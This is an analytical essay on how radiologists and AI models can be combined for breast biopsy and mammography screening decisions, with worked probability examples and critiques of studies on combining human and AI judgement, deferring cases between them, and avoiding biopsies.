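In theory, a radiologist who has both the mammogram and a model's output should decide at least as well, on average, as one who has only the mammogram. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who revise probabilities correctly and pick the option with the best expected outcome cannot expect to gain by ignoring free evidence before they choose. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

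A radiologist can always ignore the model and decide as they would have without it. For each possible output, the best choice is therefore at least as good as that original decision, and so the average result over all outputs is at least as good too. The average is strictly better if some outputs would change the decision.

Suppose 1,000 women each have a finding with a 3% risk of cancer, and a missed cancer does as much harm as 49 benign biopsies, as the 2% threshold implies. Without a model, all the women have a biopsy, and 970 of the biopsies are benign. With a model, the women are sorted into a low-risk group of 487, two of whom have cancer, and a high-risk group of 513, 28 of whom have cancer. The low-risk group's risk is 0.4%, so those women wait, and the two missed cancers do as much harm as 98 benign biopsies. The high-risk group's risk is 5.5%, so those women have biopsies, 485 of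 which are benign. Total harm falls from the equivalent of 970 benign biopsies to 583.

The two women with cancer in the low group are worse off, because without the model they would have had a biopsy. Good's result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the average outcome. If the model had left both groups above 2%, nobody's care would have changed.

### What a model adds to what the radiologist knows

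Likewise, the radiologist's knowledge is extra evidence for anyone relying on the model, and using it takes only the radiologist's time. If someone combines that knowledge with the model's output correctly, the pair can't do worse than either alone. For synergy, where the pair does better than either alone, each must also have information that the other lacks and that could change the decision.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, turn this into a measurement. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce expected harm if someone used it perfectly. A model's value to a particular radiologist is then

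value of both together − value of the radiologist's information alone

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the value a model adds to a radiologist's judgment to the model's value by itself can be any number from zero up. The ratio is close to zero when the model repeats what the radiologist has already noticed. It is very large when a disease is so rare that neither source of evidence alone can raise the estimated risk above the treatment threshold, but the two together can.

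A hospital that wants a decision aid may get more from a less accurate model that catches what radiologists tend to overlook than from the model with the highest AUC. It has more reason to care about accuracy alone if it wants a decision-maker. IAIA-BL looks weak as an aid because it scores only the margin, which the radiologist has normally already judged.

### Combining two good estimates

Combining two estimates can be hard even for people with no biases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that the human and the model are both well calibrated and that a fixed rule turns their two estimates of the risk into a yes or a no. The rule might average the estimates, for instance, or follow whichever party is more confident. Peng and colleagues prove that every such rule, except those that practically always follow the same party, will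 in some settings get fewer cases right than the less accurate party alone.

A hypothetical group of 35 patients shows how this can happen. Peng and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally, so the threshold for a yes is 50% here instead of 2%.

| Patients | Radiologist's estimate | Model's estimate | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | cancer |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | cancer |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | benign |
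| 27 | 10% | 10% | benign |

The radiologist and the model are both calibrated. Of the five patients the radiologist puts at 60%, three have cancer, and of the 30 put at 10%, three do. The model's figures are the same. Each alone gets 30 of the 35 patients right. Averaging their estimates gives 35% in the first two rows, so it classifies all six cancers as benign and gets 27 patients right. Following whichever of the two is more confident also gets 27 right.

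Yet the two estimates together contain enough information to get all 35 right, because in this group disagreement always means cancer and agreement always means no cancer. Discovering this pattern requires past cases with both estimates and the pathology result, since neither the radiologist's record nor the model's record shows it alone. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Good's, which assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how the two sources of evidence behave together.

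Peng and colleagues suggest that combining two estimates tends to work when they are independent or when someone has learned from data how they behave together. A radiologist and a model reading the same mammogram are unlikely to be independent, so a breast clinic would need data on how their estimates behave together.

The one exception is when a calibrated party puts the risk at exactly 0 or 100%. It is then always right and can safely overrule the other. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. The Duke team similarly expects radiologists to dismiss IAIA-BL's prediction if the reasons are plainly wrong. But a party that is only 95% sure can't safely overrule the other, because the 95% may not hold among the cases where they disagree.

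### Giving the model too little or too much weight

Real radiologists also make mistakes when they revise their estimates. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues model these mistakes in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team is three economists and Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard.

In their model, the radiologist has up to two signals. One is everything the radiologist has learned about the case without AI, from the image and the patient's history. The other is the AI's prediction. The radiologist forms a belief about whether disease is present and acts when

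odds of disease > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

This is the biopsy rule derived earlier, and a 2% threshold sets the right-hand side at 1/49. The mistakes enter through the way the radiologist arrives at the odds. Agarwal and colleagues write the formula in logarithms, which is equivalent to

updated odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The update is correct only if the likelihood ratio compares cancers and benign findings that look the same to this radiologist, and b and d are both 1. Automation bias means b is greater than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's output too much weight relative to their own information. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d.

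In the table, the radiologist alone puts the chance of cancer at 3%, which is high enough to call for a biopsy. The AI's output varies in how reassuring it is, and d is 1 throughout.

| AI's likelihood ratio | Correct update | Half weight (b = 0.5) | Double weight (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.3%, biopsy | 2.6%, biopsy | 1.7%, wait |
| 0.5 | 1.5%, wait | 2.1%, biopsy | 0.8%, wait |
| 0.25 | 0.8%, wait | 1.5%, wait | 0.2%, wait |

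With half weight, the radiologist misses one chance to spare a woman a biopsy, in the second row, but does no worse there than without AI. In general, an underweighted update always falls between the radiologist's own estimate and the correct one. If it crosses the 2% threshold, the correct estimate does too, so any change it makes to the decision is an improvement. With double weight, the estimate can overshoot, as in the first row, where the radiologist cancels a biopsy that both the correct update and the radiologist's own reading would have supported.

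A sceptical radiologist therefore wastes some of the AI's value but still benefits from it, whereas one who trusts it too much may do worse than they would alone. The sceptic is only guaranteed to benefit if d stays at 1, meaning that radiologists keep full confidence in their own reading when they have a second opinion. If d falls to 0.9, the formula moves every estimate towards 50%, which raises the estimate for a low-risk lesion. An estimate of 1.5% becomes 2.3%, which is enough for a biopsy, even when the AI's output carries no information.

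### Counting the same evidence twice

The other mistake Agarwal and colleagues describe is "signal dependence neglect", which here means ignoring the overlap between the information the AI used and the information the radiologist used. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the two findings are independent both among women with cancer and among women without it, so that within each group, knowing one finding doesn't help predict the other. Two readings of the same blurred edge don't meet this condition.

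Suppose a woman's risk is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, before anyone examines the finding. The radiologist notices a slightly irregular margin, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The AI's score alone would also multiply them by 1.5.

| | Calculation | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's finding only | 1/99 × 1.5 | 1.5% | Wait |
| Both, independent | 1/99 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 2.2% | Biopsy |
| Both, AI's score based on the same margin | 1/99 × 1.5 × 1 | 1.5% | Wait |

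If the findings are independent, neither alone justifies a biopsy but the two together do, which is the kind of synergy Amin and colleagues describe. If the AI's score reflects only the margin the radiologist has already considered, it adds no information and the right multiplier is 1. If the findings partly overlap, the right multiplier is in between. The woman should have a biopsy only if the AI's score still multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.35 or more among findings with this kind of margin.

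A radiologist who ignores the complete overlap between her evidence and the AI's will send this woman for a biopsy she wouldn't have had without AI. Biopsying 100 women like her would lead to about 98.5 benign biopsies, while waiting would do as much harm as 73. The radiologist and the AI both read the margin correctly, so the harm comes entirely from counting it twice.

Distrust of the AI can partly cancel this error. With b at 0.5, the same radiologist gets 1.8% and correctly waits. But this is luck. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive weights, there are findings where a radiologist who ignores the overlap decides worse with AI than without it.

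Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. For example, an AI might usually score masses with obvious spicules around 80% but give one of them 20%. That score may be high compared with masses in general, so a radiologist who considers it in isolation becomes more worried. But it is low for a spiculated mass and should make the radiologist less worried. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted their formula to radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, the version that fit best had radiologists ignoring the overlap and giving the AI too little weight.

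The amount of overlap also affects which arrangement is best as models improve. Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the model's information that is redundant given the human's, and assume that people always ignore this redundancy. With little overlap, a model helps from the start, and the pair is best until the model is good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes people's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until it improves. With high overlap, the assisted human is never the best option, so the best arrangement goes straight from human alone to model alone.

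In all three cases, the model eventually does best by itself. But this conclusion depends on people never getting better at using models, and Amin and colleagues stress how much such learning matters. It also depends on overlap staying roughly fixed as the model improves. That seems reasonable for a mammography model that works from the image alone, but not for one that later gets the patient's records, which contain some of the information that only the radiologist had before.

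An interpretable model such as IAIA-BL might help prevent double counting. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a different design, in which an algorithm selects a few features of the case to show the person deciding. The designer then has to predict how people will interpret those features. Radiologists could instead record their own estimates, and software could combine them with the model's. Agarwal and colleagues leave this for future work because radiologists might respond strategically. A radiologist who is afraid of missing a cancer could enter 10% instead of 3% to ensure a biopsy. If the software also applied the 2% threshold for biopsy, it would be a decision-maker, even though it uses the radiologist's opinion.

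### Deferral: choosing who decides each case

Another way to avoid bad combinations is not to combine. A deferral rule sends each case either to the model or to a human. Agarwal and colleagues also allow a third destination, the human with the model's output. For each possible AI prediction, their rule picks the option with the lowest value of

m × expected decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time

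Here m is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis. In the decision loss, each false alarm counts as a fraction of a miss, and the AI's running cost is zero. The rule uses only the AI's prediction, so software can apply it before a radiologist opens the case.

The next table gives invented losses for 1,000 cases in each of three score ranges, measured in missed cancers.

| AI's score | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
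|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Middling | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| High | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Suppose a reading costs $10 and a missed cancer counts as $100,000. Reading 1,000 cases then costs as much as 0.1 of a missed cancer, so we add 0.1 to the last two columns. The AI alone should now decide the cases with very low scores, because its total of 0.50 is lower than the pair's 0.55. The radiologist alone should decide those with middling scores, and the pair those with high scores. If a missed cancer counts as $1 million, the cost of reading shrinks to 0.01 and the pair has the lowest total in the first row too, at 0.46. How many women the AI decides for therefore depends on a value judgement about money as well as on accuracy.

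If radiologists updated perfectly on the AI's output, the rule for assigning cases would never have them work without it, because extra information can't hurt their decisions on average. The AI would decide alone when adding a radiologist would improve the decision too little to justify their time, and the two together would handle the rest. Sending middling cases to an unassisted radiologist makes sense only because radiologists misuse the AI's output.

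Deferral always gives up some information. When the AI decides alone, nobody considers the lump the woman can feel, and when the radiologist decides alone, the AI's output goes unused. A deferral system therefore can't beat a radiologist and AI whose information is combined perfectly, except by saving time, but it can beat the imperfect combination found in practice. It can also beat either the radiologist or the AI deciding every case alone, provided they are better at different cases and the rule sends each case to the better one. To learn which cases each is better at, the hospital needs past cases with readings from both and known outcomes, the same joint data that Peng and colleagues call for.

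Sorting cases may also change how radiologists behave. If they know the AI has kept the easy cases, they can infer that the cases they receive are harder or riskier than usual. They then know something about the AI's prediction without having seen it, and may overreact. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a collaborative system could change expectations in this way, but their calculation does not include this effect.

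### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

In July 2025, Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an editorial in the journal *Radiology* arguing that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarised the proposal in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar argues that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. He and Topol also reject complete automation, and propose three workflows.

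| Workflow | What the AI does | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records | Interprets the images |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Reads the images before the AI starts |
| Case allocation | Handles some cases alone | Handles others alone, and some together with the AI |

Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation. They describe three versions, in which the AI rules out normal cases, estimated risk determines who reads a case, or the division depends on the case's complexity. They think AI-first systems need to become much better at handling a patient's context before hospitals use them widely.

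Only case allocation is a form of deferral. In the other two workflows, the radiologist interprets every case, and the AI does a different job before or afterwards. This reduces the overlap between them, since summarising a patient's records is a different task from reading the mammogram. But the radiologist still has to judge how far to trust the summary, and may never learn that it left out a sister's breast cancer. Case allocation also leaves some cases to be shared between the radiologist and the AI, and all the problems of combining their judgements apply to those cases. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the workflows to blur in practice. A trauma centre could let AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have doctors go first when teaching residents.

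Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI and so has a commercial interest in how hospitals divide this work. But in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Rajpurkar also says the argument might not last, because the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools, and systems that look for many conditions at once, like the company's own, could change how well people and AI work together.

### The case for a teammate

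*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. It argues against fully autonomous systems and doesn't respond directly to Rajpurkar and Topol. It proposes that AI gather data, find patterns and handle paperwork, while clinicians supply context and ethical judgement and remain accountable.

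Some of its evidence fits this conclusion poorly. It cites a study in which skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI support because they deferred to the AI when it disagreed with them. That is a reason to keep AI away from their decisions, or at least to change how they receive its advice. It also cites a Stanford experiment on multi-agent AI systems. A system built from the best agent for each subtask diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly, while one built from weaker but better-integrated agents diagnosed 77.4%. No humans shared the work, so the experiment is little evidence about human teammates, but it suggests that errors can arise when a case passes from one stage to the next, which is also a problem for AI-first workflows.

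The two camps agree about some easy cases. *Beyond autonomy* accepts that AI can report normal chest X-rays alone, a low-risk, high-volume task. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist interviewed by Orenstein, says that AI might work best without oversight on screening studies that are almost certainly normal. They disagree about harder cases, which include most biopsy decisions. In some studies, AI alone beat experts using AI, which Langlotz takes as a sign that clinicians need training. Nina Kottler of the company Radiology Partners wants specialists who can read the images independently to oversee the AI's findings, aided by explanations and confidence scores. Kottler's practice found that AI caught disease that doctors missed, and that doctors caught disease that AI missed. This supports the condition that each has information the other lacks, but doesn't show that doctors combine it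 well.

Kottler also points out that AI is more reliable at ruling disease out where disease is rare. About 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. If a model with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity read their scans, only 0.06% of the women it cleared would have cancer. Among US women who have a biopsy, about 35% have cancer, and 5.1% of those the same model cleared would have it, well above the 2% line. However, cancer is so rare at screening that clearing every woman without looking would be right 99.4% of the time. Even so, it is much easier to find women an AI can safely clear at screening than among those already recommended for biopsy.

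The argument for case allocation in biopsy decisions assumes that the AI's score identifies the right cases in the hospital where it is used. IAIA-BL's loss of accuracy at Emory shows that this assumption can fail. The argument also assumes that a radiologist's input on the AI's cases would rarely change the decision, and that radiologists will keep misusing the AI's output even with training.

People who favor pairing radiologists with AI have to assume that the AI adds enough to what the radiologist already knows, and that radiologists can learn how much weight to give its output and how much it overlaps with their own reading. They need feedback to learn this, but a radiologist who decides against a necessary biopsy because of the AI's output may never get it, because someone else may read the follow-up scan.

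## Studies on stored cases: how many biopsies could be avoided

Researchers can most easily estimate how much a model could add to a radiologist's judgement by testing it on old cases. They collect stored images of lesions that doctors have already biopsied, so they know which ones were cancer, and run the images through the model. They then apply a rule, such as "no biopsy if the model rates the lesion benign", and count the biopsies it would have avoided. The women have already had their biopsies, so a bad rule can't affect their care.

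Papers report the results in different ways. Suppose doctors biopsied 100 lesions, 10 of them cancers, and a rule would have cancelled 46 of the biopsies, including one of a cancer. A paper could report this as 46% fewer biopsies, 50% fewer biopsies of benign lesions, or a sensitivity of 90%. But the 2% threshold applies to the risk of cancer among the lesions the rule cleared, which is 1 in 46, or 2.2%.

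### The Leeds rule

*Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026) tested a rule on patients who had come to a large NHS breast clinic in Leeds with symptoms. Clinicians rated each lesion during a live ultrasound scan on the UK's five-point scale, where U2 means benign, U3 indeterminate or probably benign, U4 suspicious and U5 highly suspicious. Separately, a radiologist outlined each lesion on still images, and a commercial program, Koios DS Breast, assigned it a BI-RADS category. Koios played no part in the women's care.

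The rule cancels a biopsy only if three conditions all hold:

- the woman is 35 or younger
- the clinician rates the lesion U2 or U3
- Koios rates it BI-RADS 2 (benign).

Between May and December 2025, the clinic biopsied 254 lesions in 240 patients. Patients aged 35 or younger had 151 of these lesions, of which 146 were benign and five were cancers. The rule would have cancelled 87 of these 151 biopsies (58%), but none of the five that found cancer.

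Age accounts for much of this result. Only 3.5% of the younger patients had cancer, compared with 27.6% of the older ones. Wang and colleagues also cite a hospital series in which as few as 2.7% of 4A lesions in women under 35 were cancer. When the risk starts that close to the 2% threshold, even a mildly reassuring result from a model can bring it below.

Clinicians had rated 20 of the 87 lesions U2 and the other 67 U3, a rating that normally leads to a biopsy in the UK. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, revised in 2025, lets doctors skip the biopsy in women under 30 when a lesion looks like a typical fibroadenoma, but it does not extend to U3 lesions. Most of the avoided biopsies would therefore be in women whose clinician was unsure. Sharma and colleagues describe the software as a "safety layer" in a clinician-led rule, and a clinician can force a biopsy by choosing U4.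 But for the 67 U3 lesions, the clinician's rating would have led to a biopsy and the software would have cancelled it, so its role there is closer to that of a decision-maker.

It's also unclear how much Koios contributed to the rule's safety, because the paper doesn't report how clinicians had rated the five cancers. If they had rated all five U4 or U5, a rule based only on age and the clinician's opinion would also have caught all five, and would have cancelled more biopsies.

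Sharma and colleagues estimate that each avoided biopsy would free up about £1,000, or some £85,000 over the study period. Koios, the supplier, indicated that it might charge 20% of the savings, which would give it a financial interest in cancelling biopsies. The estimate is based on women having no follow-up after a cancelled biopsy. People who defend the 2% threshold usually assume that the lesion will be examined again within months. If it isn't, a missed cancer does more harm, so the acceptable risk should be lower than 2%.

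### What zero cancers in 87 can prove

If the true risk of cancer in lesions like these is r, the chance that none of 87 lesions is cancerous is (1 − r)^87. The table gives the chance of finding no cancer for several values of r, both for 87 lesions and for a larger group of 183.

| True risk | Chance of no cancers in 87 | Chance of no cancers in 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 65% | 40% |
| 1% | 42% | 16% |
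| 2% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 4.2% | about 2.5% | under 0.1% |

Finding no cancers among 87 lesions would not be very surprising if the true risk were 2% or even 3%. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 4.2%, about twice the biopsy threshold. At that risk, the chance of finding no cancers would be 2.5%.

To find how many lesions would bring the upper end down to 2%, set (1 − 0.02)^n equal to 0.025 and solve for n:

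n = log(0.025) / log(0.98) = 182.6

So the study would have needed 183 cleared lesions with no cancers among them, or 277 with one cancer. The figure of about 150 given earlier for IAIA-BL is lower because it allows a 5% chance of error on this side instead of 2.5%.

At the pace of the Leeds study, collecting 183 cleared lesions would take about a year and a half. But a trial of that size would probably fail even if the rule were safe. If the true risk were 1%, half the threshold, there would be only a 16% chance that all 183 lesions were free of cancer. A trial would need more than a thousand cleared lesions to have a good chance of showing that a 1% risk is below 2%.

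The rest of the Leeds data give some grounds for optimism. Across all ages, Koios rated 31 of the 32 cancers BI-RADS 4 or higher, and the confidence interval for its miss rate extends to 16%. At that miss rate, it would clear on average 0.8 of the five cancers in women under 36, or about 0.9% of the cleared lesions. This assumes that Koios is as likely to rate a cancer suspicious in these women as in older women, although some aggressive cancers resemble fibroadenomas, the most common breast lump in young women. It also assumes that five cancers in 151 lesions is a typical rate. The rule may well meet the 2% standard, but 87 cleared lesions are too few to establish that.

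### Biopsy if either is suspicious

On all 254 lesions, the clinicians had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 99.1%, while Koios had 96.9% and 75.7%. Koios recognised more of the cancers and the clinicians more of the benign lesions, but this difference depends heavily on the thresholds Sharma and colleagues chose. They counted a clinician's rating as suspicious only from U4 upwards, so U3 counted as clear, even though it corresponds roughly to BI-RADS 4A and 4B, where the risk of cancer is up to 50%. They counted Koios's rating as suspicious from 4A upwards, where the risk starts just above 2%. If U3 had counted as suspicious, the clinicians' sensitivity could only have risen and their specificity would have fallen. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the figures as an intrinsic advantage of either.

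The clinicians' figures also don't describe how the clinic decides on biopsies. The clinic biopsied all 254 lesions, so its actual sensitivity in this group was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The two sets of ratings can still show what happens when a clinic does a biopsy if either the clinician or the software is suspicious. If their errors are independent, a cancer escapes only when both miss it, and a benign lesion escapes biopsy only when both clear it:

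sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 0.813) × (1 − 0.969) = 99.4%

specificity = 0.991 × 0.757 = 75.0%

When the errors overlap, sensitivity is lower, though never below that of the better of the two. Specificity is never higher than that of the worse one. This rule therefore increases sensitivity but also causes more false alarms. Doing a biopsy only if both are suspicious has the opposite effect, raising specificity but missing more cancers.

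The real counts make it unnecessary to assume independence. Koios classified 58 lesions as suspicious that the clinician did not, and the clinician classified one as suspicious that Koios did not. The paper does not report whether that one lesion was the cancer that Koios missed, so two rows below have two possible values. The last column is the net benefit at the 2% threshold.

| Biopsy when | Cancers biopsied (of 32) | Benign lesions biopsied (of 222) | Net benefit |
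|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician is suspicious | 26 | 2 | 26.0 |
| Koios is suspicious | 31 | 54 | 29.9 |
| Either is suspicious | 32 or 31 | 54 or 55 | 30.9 or 29.9 |
| Both are suspicious | 25 or 26 | 2 or 1 | 25.0 or 26.0 |
| Always | 32 | 222 | 27.5 |

The "either" rule finds five or six more cancers than the clinician alone, with about 9 to 11 extra benign biopsies per additional cancer, well under 49. Biopsying everyone finds at most one more cancer than "either" and adds 167 or more benign biopsies. On these figures "either" is a good rule, but the software alone does almost as well, because the clinician adds only one lesion at these cut-offs.

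The Leeds rule for younger women works like the "either is suspicious" rule, but with a lower threshold for the software: any Koios rating above BI-RADS 2 leads to a biopsy. It reduces biopsies only because the clinic currently biopsies nearly every solid lesion. In a clinic that biopsied only lesions its doctors rated U4 or U5, adding Koios in this way would increase the number of biopsies.

### Other tests on biopsied lesions

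In 2021, a New York team published an ultrasound model tested on 44,755 examinations. *Artificial intelligence-based, semi-automated segmentation for the extraction of ultrasound-derived radiomics features* (Bartolotta, Militello and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model reduced requested biopsies by 27.8% with no loss of sensitivity. A New York model for magnetic resonance imaging followed a year later, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported that up to 20% of patients with BI-RADS 4 lesions could avoid a benign biopsy if it were used. Jan Witowski, one of its developers, told CAI2R, a New York imaging research centre, that the team had shown this "in a simulation".

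Sharma and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2023 study of Koios on biopsied lesions. The software could have reduced biopsies of benign lesions, but a clinic relying on it alone would have missed some cancers. This is a reason for the Leeds rule to require the clinician's agreement.

Recent studies of BI-RADS 4 lesions vary widely. In the table, "cleared" means the model rated the lesion as not needing a biopsy.

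| Study | Lesions tested | Benign lesions cleared | Cleared lesions that were not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, ultrasound, age 35 or younger | 151 | 87 of 146 (60%) | 0 of 87 |
| Hengyang, ultrasound, 4A only | 90 | 62 of 72 (86%) | 0 of 62 |
| Daegu, ultrasound, 4A to 4C | 110 | 42 of 78 (54%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Shenzhen, mammography, 4A to 4C | 557 | 233 of 304 (77%) | 48 of 281 (17%) |

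The Shenzhen study, *Reducing unnecessary biopsies of BI-RADS 4 lesions* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), reports in its abstract that the model could avoid 40.6% of unnecessary biopsies. The abstract omits that 48 of the 281 lesions the model classified as benign were malignant or high-risk. High-risk lesions are not cancer, but surgery sometimes reveals cancer beside them. The paper doesn't give the number of cancers among the 48. If the model missed cancers and high-risk lesions at the same rate, about 37 were cancers, or one for every six benign biopsies avoided.

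The Shenzhen team counted high-risk lesions with the cancers. On that count, the model's net benefit at a 2% threshold is 205 − 71/49, or 203.6, compared with 246.8 for biopsying everyone, so women would be much better off without the model.

Obvious cancers in categories 4B and 4C raise the model's overall sensitivity to 81%. It flagged 131 of the 142 malignant or high-risk lesions in those categories (92%), but only 74 of 111 in category 4A (67%). The 4A figure matters most because nobody proposes to cancel biopsies of 4C lesions. Cancer was unusually common in the Shenzhen 4A group, at 18%. But even at the 8.8% rate in the hospital series described earlier, a model with this accuracy would leave a cancer risk of about 4% among the lesions it cleared.

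*Effect of a Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Ultrasound System* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Daegu, South Korea, found that results depended on breast density. In extremely dense breasts, the software cleared 25 lesions, one of which was atypical or malignant. In the least dense group, it cleared six, two of which were not benign. The researchers suggest that a mixture of fat and glandular tissue produces shapes that resemble lesions. They started with 165 patients and analysed 110 lesions, excluding, for example, images with a measuring mark that interfered with the software, though such images would still occur in a working clinic.

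The best figures in the table are from Hengyang, where Yang and colleagues tested their 4A ultrasound model. However, their paper is inconsistent about how many biopsies the model would avoid. The abstract gives 24 of 74 benign nodules (32.4%), but the test set had 72 benign nodules, and the model cleared 62. The paper also reports a net benefit of 0.28 per patient at a threshold of 30%, although net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have cancer, which was 0.20. The reported range of thresholds at which the model beats biopsying everyone starts at 5%, so it excludes the 2% at which doctors decide.

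Designers can limit missed cancers by fixing a high sensitivity first and accepting whatever reduction in biopsies it allows. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* (Wu, Bartak and Sharma, 2026) summarises two such models. One, from 2023, combined mammograms with health records. At 99% sensitivity, it reduced unnecessary biopsies by 13% and missed 1.3% of malignancies. The other, from 2024, cleared 25% of benign lesions when set to catch 95% of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a very early cancer confined to the milk ducts. These reductions are much smaller than those in the table, and I expect a safe rule for ordinary category 4 lesions to achieve something closer to them.

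The harm from a missed cancer also depends on its type. The 2023 model was worse at recognising DCIS than cancers in general, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.88 on Israeli data. Only some DCIS becomes invasive, so missing a case probably does less harm on average than the 49-to-1 ratio implies.

### Adding a weak model to an expert

Bartolotta and colleagues tested software that combined a radiologist's rating with measurements of the image. Two radiologists with more than 30 years' experience rated 352 breast lesions on ultrasound at hospitals in Palermo and Cefalù, in Sicily. The team measured the shape and texture of each lesion in a still image. It then trained the software on the 237 lesions from Palermo to predict cancer from these measurements and the radiologist's BI-RADS category, and tested it on the other 115, from Cefalù.

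The image measurements were nearly useless by themselves, with a sensitivity of 0.544 and a specificity of 0.6. The Cefalù radiologist had a sensitivity of 0.933 and a specificity of 0.9. Adding the measurements to the radiologist's assessment lowered sensitivity to 0.756 and raised specificity to 0.928. The combination cleared two more women with benign lesions than the radiologist alone, but missed cancer in eight more.

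Good's ideal decision-maker would have given the image measurements almost no weight, but this program had to learn the weights from 237 lesions and a different radiologist's ratings. The combination had seemed to work well in Palermo, with a sensitivity of 0.914, but the program probably picked up patterns that didn't hold in Cefalù.

This did not show in the AUC, which was 0.917 for the radiologist and 0.925 for the combination. So the program ranked the lesions about equally well but used a much worse cutoff.

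### Decision referral in German screening

In a deferral system, either the AI or the doctor decides each case, so their opinions don't need to be combined. Two teams tested such systems on large collections of screening mammograms. The decision at this stage is whether to recall a woman for further tests, and any decision about a biopsy comes later.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) called their version "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Vara, a Berlin company that develops the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The study used 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German screening sites, with two of the sites used only for testing.

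The model gives every examination a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software fills in a normal report. All other examinations go to the radiologist, who reads them without seeing the model's output. If the score is above an upper threshold and the radiologist considers the examination normal, a warning appears, which the researchers call a safety net.

The table shows results at the two test sites, which supplied 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

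| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model did worse than the radiologists overall, but decision referral, which used the model only when its score was very high or very low and left the rest to a radiologist, did better than both. On the examinations with very high or very low scores, the model's AUC was 0.982. Decision referral classed 63.0% of examinations as normal without a reading by that radiologist.

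If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, the gain in sensitivity would let one radiologist find about one more cancer for every 6,400 women and raise about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women.

The researchers had set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it. The software would automatically report the other 3% or so as normal. Because cancer is rare at screening, those cancers would make up only about 0.03% of the examinations the software cleared.

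A screening programme can adjust the thresholds to suit its priorities. At one setting, the software cleared 73.8% of examinations, specificity rose to 95.9%, and sensitivity was about the same as the radiologist's. At another, it cleared 44.5% and sensitivity rose to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0%.

The data included only cancers that double reading had found at screening, so sensitivity here is the share of those cancers that a single reader or the system also caught. Interval cancers were excluded, so the study can't show whether the model would have spotted cancers that both radiologists missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists accept every normal report and every warning. German screening sites later tried the approach on real patients in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

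### CoDoC: learning when to defer

Leibig and colleagues found their thresholds by trying different values. When the data contain few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good but perform differently on new patients. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a system named CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind.

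For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't use the image, so a hospital can add it to a commercial model without access to the model's workings. CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the model does better at each score, and smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few odd cases don't dominate.

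In an invented example, the past cases include 200 cancers and 10,000 healthy women. One range of scores, in which the model flags every case as suspicious, contains 10 of the cancers and 300 of the healthy women. The clinician caught 8 of those cancers and cleared 240 of those healthy women. Deferring to the clinician in this range would miss 2 of the 200 cancers, lowering sensitivity by 1 percentage point, but would clear 240 of the 10,000 healthy women, raising specificity by 2.4 points. If the hospital gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, CoDoC should defer. If it gives sensitivity four times the weight of specificity, the loss counts as 4 against a gain of 2.4, and CoDoC should use the model's result.

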